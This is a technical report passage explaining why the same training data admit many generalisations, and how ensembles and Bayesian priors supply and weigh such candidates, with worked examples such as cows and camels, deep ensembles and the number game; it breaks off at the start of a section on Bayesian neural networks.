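# Ensemble methods and Bayesian priors as sources of candidate generalisations in machine learning

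## Why do the same training data allow several generalisations?

In supervised machine learning, an engineer supplies inputs with their correct labels, such as photographs with the names of the animals in them, and a learning algorithm searches for a function that reproduces those labels and can also label new inputs. Each function the algorithm could choose is a hypothesis, and its training error is the share of training examples it labels wrongly. Many hypotheses usually reach the same low training error but give different answers on new inputs. Each of them is a candidate generalisation, one possible way to extend the data.

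Ensembles and Bayesian methods both work with several generalisations that fit the same data. An ensemble is a set of models that engineers train separately, or as separate output heads on one network, so that several candidates are available at once. Bayesian methods start from a prior, which is a set of weights on hypotheses that the designer fixes before seeing the data.

### Cows on grass, camels on sand

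*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) gives the standard illustration, a hypothetical network trained to tell cows from camels. In its training photographs, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts. The trained network fails on easy pictures of cows on sandy beaches because it has in effect learned to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

In a stricter version of the example, every cow in the training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. An animal rule, which depends only on the animal's shape, and a background rule, which depends only on the colour of the ground, then both have zero training error. For a cow in the desert, however, the animal rule outputs "cow" and the background rule outputs "camel". The background is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in training but not where people will use the model. Because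 it predicts every training label, this is a case of complete correlation, and no training example distinguishes the shortcut from the intended feature.

If an input consists only of an animal and a background, there are four kinds of photograph and 2⁴ = 16 possible rules. The training data contradict twelve of those and leave four:

| Photograph | In training? | Animal rule | Background rule | "Cow" only if both fit | "Cow" if either fits |
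|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | yes | cow | cow | cow | cow |
| Camel on sand | yes | camel | camel | camel | camel |
| Cow on sand | no | cow | camel | camel | cow |
| Camel on grass | no | camel | cow | camel | cow |

These four make up the consistent set, which contains all the hypotheses whose error on the training distribution is at or near the minimum. The training distribution is the source of the labelled data, here pastures with cows and deserts with camels. The target distribution is the source of the inputs the model will receive in use. Disagreement is the share of inputs on which two candidates give different answers, and it depends heavily on which distribution is used to measure it. Disagreement between the animal rule and the background rule is zero on the training distribution and one half on a target distribution in which all four kinds of photograph are equally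 common.

Engineers usually test the finished model on labelled examples held back from training, but these come from the same pastures and deserts, so the background rule passes that test too. More photographs from the same places wouldn't help either, because they can only rule out hypotheses that make mistakes on the training distribution, and the background rule makes none.

### Counting the possibilities

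With realistic inputs, the consistent set has far more than four members. Suppose there are q classes and n new inputs without labels. An unrestricted learner, which can adopt any function, can label the new inputs in qⁿ ways. Ten photographs have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible labellings with two classes and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 with three. The training data exclude none of them, because the label of one input does not logically determine the label of another.

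The data also give no reason to prefer one surviving function over another. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows by counting that every possible label for a new input appears in equally many of the surviving functions. The first photograph is a cow in 512 of the 1,024 labellings. The paper's example uses the whole numbers from 0 to 18 as both inputs and outputs. Three observations (4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11) leave 19¹⁶ functions, about 288 quintillion. One is f(x) = x, which sends 0 to 0. Another is x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), taken as a remainder after division by 19, which sends 0 to 9. Nearly everyone prefers the first, but nothing in the three observations supports that preference. Nor is it a reason to prefer f(x) = x that it belongs to a small family, the 361 straight lines, because the paper constructs a family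 of 361 cubics that contains the second function.

The no-free-lunch theorems show that no learning method does better than random guessing on unseen inputs when performance is averaged over every possible way of labelling them. The overview *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) explains that for every situation in which a classifier does well on new inputs, there is an inverse situation in which it does correspondingly badly.

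This result is easy to overinterpret, because the average gives equal weight to every labelling. Nearly all labellings are patternless, and we need not assume that the world is like that. David Wolpert, who proved early versions of the theorems, shows in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) that an algorithm's performance outside the training set depends on how well it is aligned with the labellings that actually occur. The theorems still support what Sterkenburg and Grünwald, in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022), regard as the central insight of the field: no purely data-driven algorithm can succeed in all circumstances, so every algorithm that generalises has an inductive bias, which makes it prefer one hypothesis consistent with the training data to another.

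A learner can pick up only part of the right bias from experience with earlier tasks. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that a list of past tasks is itself a training set, and the same count applies to the next task on the list. People often extrapolate successfully from past tasks because they already expect new tasks to resemble old ones, and that expectation has to come from somewhere other than the data.

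### From version spaces to underspecification

Tom Mitchell introduced the term "version space" in work of 1977 and 1982 for the subset of a learner's hypotheses that classify every training example correctly. His textbook chapter *Concept Learning and the General-to-Specific Ordering* (1997) gives the example of learning on which days a man called Aldo enjoys his favourite water sport. Six attributes (sky, air temperature, humidity, wind, water and forecast) distinguish 96 kinds of day. A learner limited to conjunctions, such as "sunny sky and strong wind", has 973 hypotheses, of which six fit the four labelled days in the training data. All six give the same label to some new days, but for a sunny, warm day with light wind, three predict that Aldo will enjoy his sport and three predict that he won't.

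Mitchell then removes the restriction to conjunctions, so the learner may adopt any of the 2⁹⁶ (roughly 8 × 10²⁸) ways of dividing the days. The same four examples leave 2⁹² of them. On every unseen day, exactly half of these give one answer and half give the other, because each has a counterpart that differs from it only on that day. The restriction therefore made generalisation possible, and it was an unchecked assumption about Aldo.

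A version space contains only hypotheses that agree with every training example, so a single wrong label eliminates the true hypothesis. Because real data are noisy, later definitions include any model whose error is close to the best available. The statistician Leo Breiman made this version of the idea famous. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, describes two statisticians who fit different models to the same data. Both models pass the standard checks, yet they give different pictures of the mechanism behind the data and lead to different conclusions. He called this multiplicity of good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Breiman was criticising the habit of drawing conclusions about nature from whichever model happened to fit. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*,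 notes that he did not claim to have noticed the phenomenon first. She adds that researchers can now enumerate or represent the whole set of good models for some simple model types, such as decision trees.

Zuin and Veloso (2025), in *A 6 or a 9?*, state the modern definition, which they take from earlier work by Fisher and colleagues:

R(H, ε) = { h in H : E[L(h)] ≤ E[L(h_ref)] + ε }

Here H is the collection of hypotheses under consideration, E[L(h)] is the average loss of hypothesis h over the population, h_ref is a reference model and ε is a tolerance. For example, if the loss is the share of mistakes, a reference model that errs on 5% of inputs and a tolerance of 0.01 give a set containing every hypothesis in H that errs on at most 6%. "Version space", "Rashomon set" and "near-optimal set" are names for versions of what this report calls the consistent set.

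*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) turned a statistical curiosity into an explanation of why deployed systems fail. A problem is underspecified when some hypotheses consistent with the training data disagree on inputs that matter. The paper distinguishes this from an older and better-known problem, in which a model needs a shortcut to get the best possible training score. It cites a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may have conveyed the doctors' judgement, which the skin in the picture might not reveal, so a model that ignored the ink would have scored worse. Every well-trained model should then show the same defect, whereas models trained by the same recipe should show different defects when the problem is underspecified. One can test which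 case applies by training several models and comparing their defects.

The same data can support several generalisations in models other than neural networks, even when the form of the model is exactly right. D'Amour and colleagues use a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average duration D of an infection. Early in an outbreak, case numbers grow at the rate β − 1/D, so the data determine only that difference. Growth is 0.3 a day both when D = 1 day and β = 1.3 and when D = 10 days and β = 0.4, so the early case curves are practically identical. But the standard formula for the peak gives about 3% of the population infected at once under the first pair and about 40% under the second.

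### Same score, different behaviour

In the main image experiment of their 2020 paper, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that controls chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The researchers checked that all 50 scored alike on held-out ImageNet photographs, then stress-tested them on heavily, artificially corrupted versions of those photographs and on ObjectNet, a set of pictures of familiar objects in unusual settings.

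| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

The spread in accuracy between copies is more than twenty times as large on pixelated images as on the ordinary test. Scores on the ordinary test were also little use for predicting which copies would cope better with corrupted images, because their correlations with the corruption scores were weak and none was clearly different from zero. But the accuracies barely differ on images with altered brightness or on ObjectNet.

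Two models can be equally accurate but make mistakes on different pictures. Pairs of copies gave different answers on 16% of the held-out ImageNet photographs and on 51% of ObjectNet. They disagreed on about 25% of the ImageNet photographs showing object types that ObjectNet also contains, which is a fairer comparison. Disagreement therefore roughly doubled outside the training distribution, although average accuracy on ObjectNet was nearly the same for every copy.

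As the authors acknowledge, changing the seed explores only a small part of the set of models consistent with the training data. None of the 50 copies was good at pixelated images. The experiment shows that the data did not determine the models' behaviour, but it does not show that more seeds would eventually produce a model with the intended behaviour.

The same effect appears in models newer than ResNet-50. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model built around a two-billion-parameter language model, using 460 hours of clean recorded speech and six random seeds. All six runs started from identical weights, so they differed only in the later randomness of training, such as the order of the recordings. On held-out speech from the same source, their word error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other,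 but on Common Voice, a different collection of recordings, they spanned 8.57 points. The seed that did best on the held-out speech, the usual test for choosing a model, did worst on Common Voice.

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, trained 278 models rather than six, but in a much more artificial setting. They used small Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and trained them on statements about geometric relations among 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. After this first stage, the models' losses were within 5% of one another. The researchers then trained each model on a new task, finding the angle between two lines that join pairs of cities. In every training example, the four cities came either all from the Americas or all from the rest of the world. On new examples of that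 kind, the median model reached an accuracy of 0.89. On examples that mixed the two regions, accuracy ranged from 0.07 to 0.50 depending on the seed. First-stage loss did little to predict which models would generalise best. The 27 models with the lowest loss included only two of the best fifteen, about as many as a random draw would give. This seven-fold range is not an estimate of the range in commercial systems, but it shows that models can generalise very differently even when they look alike on every routine measurement.

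A developer who trains one model gets one of the many generalisations that fit the training data, and she cannot tell from the training score which one it is. To do better than accept whichever one she gets, she needs a way to obtain several candidates that differ on the inputs that matter, and grounds for choosing among them when they all fit the training labels.

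## How does an ensemble produce different answers to a new input?

Training several models on the same data is the simplest way to get several candidates, but something has to vary between the models: the training examples, the features a model can use, or the random choices made during training. Training is a calculation, so repeating it exactly gives the same function. In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) found that networks trained on one type of chip with identical starting weights and identical batches of data always learned the same function.

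### Resampled data and random features

Bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, trains each member of the ensemble on a different version of the training set and averages the members' outputs. Each version contains N examples drawn at random from the N available, with each example put back before the next draw, so some examples appear several times and others are left out. The probability of missing a given example is 1 − 1/N on a single draw and (1 − 1/N)ᴺ over all N draws. For ten examples that is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and for large N it approaches 0.37. Each member therefore trains on about 63% of the distinct examples.

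Bagging works well with decision trees, which classify an input by a sequence of questions about its features. Leaving out a few training examples can change the first question in a tree and everything below it.

The random subspace method instead gives each member a random subset of the features. Breiman's random forests (2001) combine the two ideas by resampling the data for each tree and restricting the features it can use. These restrictions make the individual trees worse, but the trees also make different mistakes. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) note in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* that random forests generally outperform bagged trees, which outperform single trees.

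Neither method is sure to separate the animal rule from the background rule in the cow and camel example. If every cow in the training set stands on grass, every cow in a resampled set does too, so both rules still fit perfectly. Random feature subsets can separate the rules if the animal's shape and the colour of the ground are separate columns in a table. Members trained only on the shape column must learn the animal rule and members trained only on the colour column must learn the background rule, so they will give different answers for a cow in the desert. This is much harder with photographs, because a random subset of pixels will usually show some of the animal and some of the ground.

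### The deep-ensemble procedure

Neural networks can differ even when they are trained on the same examples and features. A network's weights are the adjustable numbers that determine its outputs. Training starts with random weights and repeatedly adjusts them slightly, each time to reduce the loss on a small batch of examples. Many settings of the weights fit the data well, and the starting weights and the order of the batches both affect which one training reaches.

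Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, built a simple procedure on this fact:

1. Choose a network design, a loss function that rewards accurate probabilities, and the number of members M (the recommended default is 5).
2. Give each member its own random starting weights.
3. Train each member separately on the whole training set, with the examples in a different random order.
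4. For a new input x, average the members' probabilities for each label y: p(y | x) = (1/M) Σ pₘ(y | x).

If three members give "cow" probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, for example, the ensemble gives it 0.6.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also tried bagging and found that it made the results worse. Networks usually benefit from more data, and random starting weights already supply variety, so withholding 37% of the examples from each network does more harm than good. The computation required rises in proportion to M, the number of networks in the ensemble. According to *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024), Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried ensembles of 5 to 15 networks and found that five clearly outperformed one, while going beyond ten added little.

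Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the data order separately. Both made the models' predictions differ, but the starting weights had the larger effect. When people adapt an existing large model, all the copies start from the same weights, so usually only the data order varies. This can still have a large effect, as it did in the speech-recognition runs of Ginjala and colleagues.

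### Why averaging reduces error

For squared error, there is an exact relation between an ensemble's error and the differences among its members. Let f₁, …, f_M be the members' predictions for one input, f̄ their mean and y the truth. Each member's error splits into two parts:

fₘ − y = (fₘ − f̄) + (f̄ − y)

Squaring both sides gives

(fₘ − y)² = (fₘ − f̄)² + 2(fₘ − f̄)(f̄ − y) + (f̄ − y)²

Now average over the members. The middle term vanishes, because deviations from a mean always add up to zero. Rearranging what remains gives

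(f̄ − y)² = average of (fₘ − y)² − average of (fₘ − f̄)²

So the ensemble's error equals the average error of its members minus their spread around their mean. Suppose three members predict 1, 2 and 6 and the truth is 4:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| Squared error | 9 | 4 | 4 | 5.67 |
| Squared distance from the mean | 4 | 1 | 9 | 4.67 |

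The ensemble predicts 3, so its squared error is 1, which is 5.67 − 4.67. Here it does better than every member, but the identity guarantees only that its squared error is no larger than the members' average squared error. If the predictions were 4, 4 and 10, the ensemble would predict 6 and have a squared error of 4, even though two of its three members would be exactly right.

Extra spread doesn't necessarily help either. If the first set of predictions moves apart to 0, 2 and 7, the spread rises by 4 to 8.67, but the average error also rises by 4, to 9.67. The ensemble still predicts 3 and its error is still 1. Extra spread reduces the ensemble's error only if the members' average error rises by less than the spread does.

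Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called the spread "ambiguity" and could measure it on unlabelled data because its formula does not include the true value y. For classifiers, the same identity holds for the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. Under the logarithmic loss commonly used to train classifiers, the ensemble's loss is also no higher than the average loss of its members. But the size of the gain depends on the true label, as Fredsgaard and Schmidt (2025) point out in *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles*, so unlabelled inputs are not enough to calculate it.

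### Different weights can give the same function

An ensemble offers several candidate generalisations only if its members compute different functions, and members with different weights can still compute the same function. For example, a hidden unit might multiply its input by 2, replace negative results with zero and multiply the result by 3. A unit with weights of 6 and 1 instead of 2 and 3 would make the same contribution for every input. Swapping two hidden units together with all their connections also changes the list of weights without changing any output. One therefore has to compare members by their outputs for particular inputs.

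Fort and colleagues made this comparison in 2019, when it was unclear why such a crude procedure did so well against more principled methods. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared independent training runs with variations on a single run. They made the variations by taking snapshots during training, moving the final weights in random directions, switching off random units (dropout), or drawing new weights from a bell curve fitted to the weights from the last stretch of training. Several of these techniques are commonly used to approximate Bayesian inference.

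Some of the variations had weights far from those of the original run but made similar predictions. Independent runs ended with almost unrelated weights and made clearly different predictions at similar accuracy. The researchers also measured disagreement on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers that belong to none of the ten classes. They used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the uncertainty of the averaged prediction minus the average uncertainty of the members. If one member assigns all its probability to "cow" and another assigns all of it to "camel", the average is 50/50 and the divergence is 0.69, the maximum for two members. If both members predict 50/50, they are unsure but agree, so the divergence is zero. On SVHN, the divergence was 0.384 for independent runs, about 0.15 for snapshots and random directions, and 0.034 for the simplest bell curve.

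They also traced curved paths through weight space from one trained network to another. Accuracy stayed fairly constant along these paths, but the predictions changed. In this report's terms, the networks along such a path can all belong to the consistent set and still be different candidates.

### A cheap ensemble whose members agree

Because training and running several full networks is expensive, researchers have looked for ways to fit many members into one network. BatchEnsemble, from 2020, is a popular example. All its members share one weight matrix W, and member i rescales the rows and columns with two short lists of numbers, rᵢ and sᵢ:

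Wᵢ = W ∘ (rᵢ sᵢᵀ)

The circle means the two matrices are multiplied entry by entry. With a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix and four members, the method needs 1,000,000 + 4 × 2,000 = 1,008,000 numbers, whereas four separate matrices need 4,000,000.

*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) compared four-member ensembles of this kind with four separately trained networks and with dropout, using an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence between members.

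| Test images | Separate networks | Dropout | BatchEnsemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CIFAR-10 | 0.037 | 0.022 | 0.002 |
| Heavily corrupted CIFAR-10 | 0.176 | 0.088 | 0.008 |
| House numbers | 0.277 | 0.122 | 0.010 |

BatchEnsemble's accuracy on ordinary images was 93.8%, close to the 94.1% of a single network, while the separate networks together reached 95.2%. In a second experiment, with a small network that reads handwritten digits, the four BatchEnsemble members almost always gave the same answer, even for corrupted digits or pictures of clothing, and their weights were nearly identical. The method also saved little time. Training took 61 minutes when every member saw all the data, compared with 75 for the separate networks and 15 for a single one.

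The paper also proves that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight combinations available to separate networks. This does not by itself show that its members agree, because a small region of weights can contain very different functions. The measured disagreement is better evidence, though it comes from fairly small networks. The original BatchEnsemble experiments used larger networks and longer training, and their reported results were stronger, but they did not measure how much the members disagreed.

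### Is an ensemble just a larger model?

Separate training produces members that disagree. Several studies have cast doubt on whether this disagreement measures ignorance, although many users assume that members differ only where the data were too sparse to settle the answer.

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one network four times as wide. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on a newer set of similar photographs. They also improved on a single ResNet-18 for largely the same images, with a correlation between their improvements of 0.81 on the original test and 0.76 on the newer one. Some correlation is inevitable because both improvements are measured against the same single network, but the improvements of two equally good ensembles would be about as strongly correlated.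 For the Brier score, the expected gain from averaging the members' predictions equals their spread. A larger network would therefore probably also do better on inputs where the spread is high.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this for a simplified network whose hidden units are random and fixed, so that training adjusts only the last layer. Their models are overparameterised, meaning that they have more hidden units (D) than training examples and can fit the training data exactly. Each member's prediction is then that of a single, infinitely wide model plus a deviation that is zero on average. Averaging infinitely many members therefore gives exactly the infinitely wide model's prediction. A finite ensemble of M members with D units each has about the same error as one model with M × D units.

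It follows that the spread measures how far a member typically is from the infinitely wide model, or how much the answer would change with more capacity. If the random features follow a bell curve, there is an explicit formula:

spread at x = r²(x) × ‖h‖² / (D − N − 1)

Here r²(x) is the uncertainty that a standard Bayesian method, the Gaussian process, assigns to the input x, and ‖h‖² is the same for all inputs. The spread is therefore largest where Bayesian uncertainty is largest, which supports the usual reading. But its size also depends on D. With six training examples, going from 200 to 400 units raises the divisor from 193 to 393, so the spread roughly halves with no additional data. With features closer to those of real networks, the pattern of spread across inputs can also differ markedly from that of Bayesian uncertainty.

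Real networks also learn their hidden features, so the proof does not cover them directly. The 2022 experiments do, and they further test the ignorance reading. Abe and colleagues confirmed that members disagree more on unfamiliar images. But when they compared familiar and unfamiliar images on which individual members were equally unsure, the extra disagreement almost disappeared. In these tests, disagreement added little information about unfamiliarity beyond a single network's own uncertainty.

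Results from climate forecasting are more favourable. McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, trained ensembles of 100 networks on simulated climate data to predict El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific. As simulated global warming moved conditions away from the training data, the members disagreed more, and this reliably signalled growing forecast errors. The members' own average uncertainty became a less reliable guide to those errors. Ensembles trained on more years of data disagreed less, as one would expect if disagreement reflected missing data.

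These results suggest caution when two members trained on the same data give different answers, because the data and the training procedure evidently allow both. Agreement is weaker evidence that the data determine the answer, since members can also agree because they were built and trained in the same way.

Users can train an ensemble's members to disagree more, but this can reduce accuracy. Abe and colleagues (2023) tested nearly 600 ensembles and found that rewarding members for differing improved ensembles of small networks but harmed ensembles of large ones. Most of a large network's predictions are already confident and correct, so training members to differ mainly makes correct predictions worse. The study measured performance on benchmarks, however, and someone looking for alternative generalisations might accept a somewhat lower score.

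### When every member takes the same shortcut

Separately trained networks make many of the same mistakes, even when they start from different random weights. Fort and colleagues give a formula for how often two classifiers would disagree if their mistakes were independent. For the ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained, the formula gives 42%, but the copies disagreed on only 16% of the held-out photographs. Some shared mistakes must come from photographs that are hard or wrongly labelled, but ensemble members also share an inductive bias because they have the same design and training method.

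When features are completely correlated, that bias can lead every member to rely on the same one. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes an experiment with images that combined a handwritten 0 or 1 with a photograph of a car or a truck. Either part was enough to predict the label, but four standard network designs all learned to use only the digit. Replacing the digits at random reduced their performance to chance, while replacing the photographs had no effect, even though a network trained on the photographs alone reached 95.4% accuracy. The paper also reports that, on its artificial datasets, ensembles of independently trained models relied only on the simplest feature.

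In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) proved that new random starts do not help in one such case. The correct label in their problem depends on whether two inputs differ, while a third input, the shortcut, matches the label in almost every training example. A two-layer network learns the shortcut first. After as much training as it would need to learn the correct rule if there were no shortcut, its answers almost always match the shortcut, even on inputs where the shortcut is wrong. As the number of inputs d grows, the probability that a network does otherwise falls at least as fast as a power of 1/d, and the probability that at least one network in an ensemble of five does otherwise is at most five times as large. The proof requires the share of training examples that contradict the shortcut to shrink towards zero. If that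 share stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns the correct rule as well.

In such a case the spread is close to zero, so the identity implies almost no improvement over the average member. If five members all assign a 2% probability to "cow" for an image of a cow in the desert, the ensemble does too, and its squared error of 0.96 equals the average squared error of its members.

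Ordinary variations in design may not be enough to make an ensemble's members differ. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* (2023) cites earlier work by Scimeca and colleagues in which neither different starting weights nor different architectures helped against strong shortcuts. A more drastic change, replacing the activation function (the formula that each hidden unit applies to its input), can work. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) reports experiments with this change on similar images that combine digits and photographs. Standard networks took the shortcut, but specially learned activation functions could steer a network towards either part of the image. The preference for the digit therefore came from the standard network's design, and every member with that design shares it, whatever its random seed.

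## How does Bayesian inference weigh many hypotheses at once?

Bayesian inference gives each hypothesis in a set a weight, updates the weights as data arrive, and makes each prediction by taking a weighted average over all the hypotheses. The set can include hypotheses that no ordinary training run would find, whereas an ensemble contains only the functions that its training runs reach and usually weights them equally.

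### Bayes' rule

In this calculation, h is a hypothesis, D is the data, and y is a possible answer for a new input x.

- The prior, p(h), is the weight of h before the data.
- The likelihood, p(D | h), is the probability of the data if h is true.
- The posterior, p(h | D), is the weight of h after the data: p(h | D) = p(D | h) p(h) / Σ p(D | h′) p(h′).
- The predictive distribution is the average of the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by the posterior: p(y | x, D) = Σ p(y | x, h) p(h | D).

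The formula for the posterior is Bayes' rule. Its denominator adds up prior times likelihood over all hypotheses h′, so the posterior weights sum to 1. The denominator is the same for every hypothesis, so one can compare two hypotheses by comparing their products of prior and likelihood. Computing the predictive distribution is called model averaging.

### The number game

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum asked people to infer an unknown set of numbers between 1 and 100 from a few random members. If the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, most people think of the powers of two. The even numbers also fit, as does "powers of two except 32", a contrived hypothesis that Murphy (2007) discusses in *Bayesian concept learning*.

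If every member of a set is equally likely to come up, the likelihood of each example is 1 divided by the size of the set, and the likelihood of four examples together is that number to the fourth power. The table shows the calculation with two different priors.

| | Even numbers | Powers of two | Powers of two except 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 50 | 6 | 5 |
| Likelihood of the four examples | 0.00000016 | 0.00077 | 0.0016 |
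| Posterior with a flat prior | 0.00007 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| An unequal prior | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |
| Posterior with the unequal prior | 0.0002 | 0.996 | 0.004 |

The unequal prior leaves most of its weight for hypotheses outside the table, which this calculation ignores.

The probability that a number belongs to the set is the sum of the weights of the hypotheses that contain it. Both "even numbers" and "powers of two" contain 32, so its probability is 0.33 with the flat prior and 0.996 with the unequal one. Only "even numbers" contains 10, so its probability is 0.00007 with the flat prior and 0.0002 with the unequal one.

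Four random even numbers would all be powers of two only about once in 4,800 tries, so the likelihood favours "powers of two" over "even numbers" by about 4,800 to 1. A prior would have to favour "even numbers" by the same ratio to cancel this out.

The likelihood favours "powers of two except 32" over "powers of two", because the contrived set is slightly smaller and so makes the four examples about twice as probable. Most people still reject the contrived set, and only the prior can justify doing so. Here the prior makes it 500 times less probable than "powers of two". But each further example that is not 32 favours the contrived set by another factor of 1.2, so it would become the more probable hypothesis after 35 examples in total.

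People can reasonably have different priors, and the same person's prior changes with the context. Murphy gives the example of the numbers 1200, 1500, 900 and 1400. Someone who believes they come from an arithmetic rule will expect 400 to belong with them but not 1183. If the numbers are healthy cholesterol levels, 1183 is the better guess.

A uniform prior over every possible set would not work, as Murphy points out in *Bayesian concept learning cont'd*. If all 2¹⁰⁰ sets of numbers up to 100 start out equally likely, then after the four examples 33 is still as likely as 32 to belong to the set, much as Mitchell's unrestricted learner was evenly split on every unseen day.

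### When the likelihood cannot choose

The likelihood could separate the even numbers from the powers of two because the examples came from the unknown set. In most supervised learning, the inputs don't depend on the hypothesis, which predicts only their labels. Without noise, every hypothesis that gets all the labels right has a likelihood of 1, so the posterior is the prior restricted to those hypotheses.

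In the strict version of the cow and camel example, four rules fit the photographs. Suppose the prior gives 0.3 to the animal rule, 0.1 to the background rule and 0.01 to each of the other two. Dividing by their total of 0.42 gives posterior weights of 0.71, 0.24, 0.02 and 0.02. The animal rule and the "cow if either fits" rule both output "cow" for a cow on sand, so the predictive probability of "cow" is 0.74. More photographs from the same places would not change this probability. The odds among the four rules are the same as in the prior, so the posterior does not establish which rule is right.

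### Do people generalise this way?

Tenenbaum showed eight people one or four examples at a time and asked them how probable it was that each of 30 other numbers belonged to the same set. After 16 alone, their ratings varied widely and were somewhat higher for numbers that seemed similar to it. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated nearly every number close to 1 if it was a power of two and close to 0 if it wasn't. In the three-hypothesis calculation with the unequal prior, the probability for 10 similarly falls from 0.11 after the first example to 0.0002 after the fourth.

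His full model had 5,083 hypotheses, made up of mathematical properties (such as "multiples of ten") and intervals (such as "16 to 23"). Its predictions matched people's ratings with an R² of 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match. R² fell to 0.74 when he replaced the likelihood with a simple check of whether each hypothesis fitted the examples, and to 0.47 when he replaced the average over hypotheses with the single smallest set that fitted. Averaging mattered most after only a few examples, when many hypotheses still had appreciable weight.

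Sanjana and Tenenbaum, in *Bayesian Models of Inductive Generalization*, used invented animal diseases to test a less obvious consequence of the dependence on a set's size. Learning that three chimps have a disease, rather than one, should make it seem *less* likely that horses can catch it, because three random patients from a large group of species would probably not all be chimps. The 24 participants' ratings fell as predicted for all five species tested, although the effect was small. A set's size is a reasonable guide only when the learner believes the examples are a random sample from it.

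### Gaussian processes: a prior over curves

We can list the hypotheses in the number game, but a curve can take infinitely many shapes. A Gaussian process is a prior over curves. The designer chooses a kernel, k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the curve's heights at two inputs, or how much they vary together. The heights at any finite list of inputs then follow a joint normal distribution with those covariances.

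A common kernel is k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)²/2). It gives a correlation of 0.88 for inputs 0.5 apart, 0.61 for inputs 1 apart and 0.01 for inputs 3 apart. Curves sampled from this prior are smooth, and at each input their heights vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1.

Now suppose one exact measurement at x = 0 gives a height of 1. Bayes' rule then gives a new bell curve for the height at every other input x, with mean k(x, 0) and variance 1 − k(x, 0)².

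| Input x | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean height | 1 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Curves sampled from this posterior all pass through the measured point and then fan out. By x = 3 they vary as much as they did before the measurement.

With N exact measurements, the formulas are:

mean = k*ᵀ K⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ K⁻¹ k*

K is the table of kernel values between the measured inputs, k* lists the kernel values between the new input and each measured one, and y lists the measured heights. The formula for the variance does not include y, so for a fixed kernel the uncertainty depends on where the heights were measured but not on their values. The computing time grows with N³, so twice as much data takes about eight times as long.

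*Quantifying Out-of-Training Uncertainty of Neural-Network based Turbulence Closures* (Grogan, Dhulipala and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this kind of uncertainty with points from a sine wave. Between 4 and 6, where there are no data, the uncertainty peaks halfway across but stays limited because the curve has to meet the points on both sides. Beyond the last data point, it grows until it covers the whole range of possible heights, because the model has not learned that the wave repeats.

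A different kernel, k(x, x′) = exp(−2 sin²(π(x − x′)/3)), allows only curves that repeat every 3 units. After the single measurement at x = 0, the height at x = 3 must then be exactly 1, with no uncertainty, whereas the first kernel gives a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1. The measurement was equally probable under both priors, so it gives no reason to prefer either. A Gaussian process's low uncertainty far from the data may therefore come only from an assumption in its kernel.

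### Bayesian neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. The usual prior is an independent normal distribution centred on zero for each weight. Each setting of the weights defines a function, so a prior on weights implies a prior on functions, though not always the one the designer intended.

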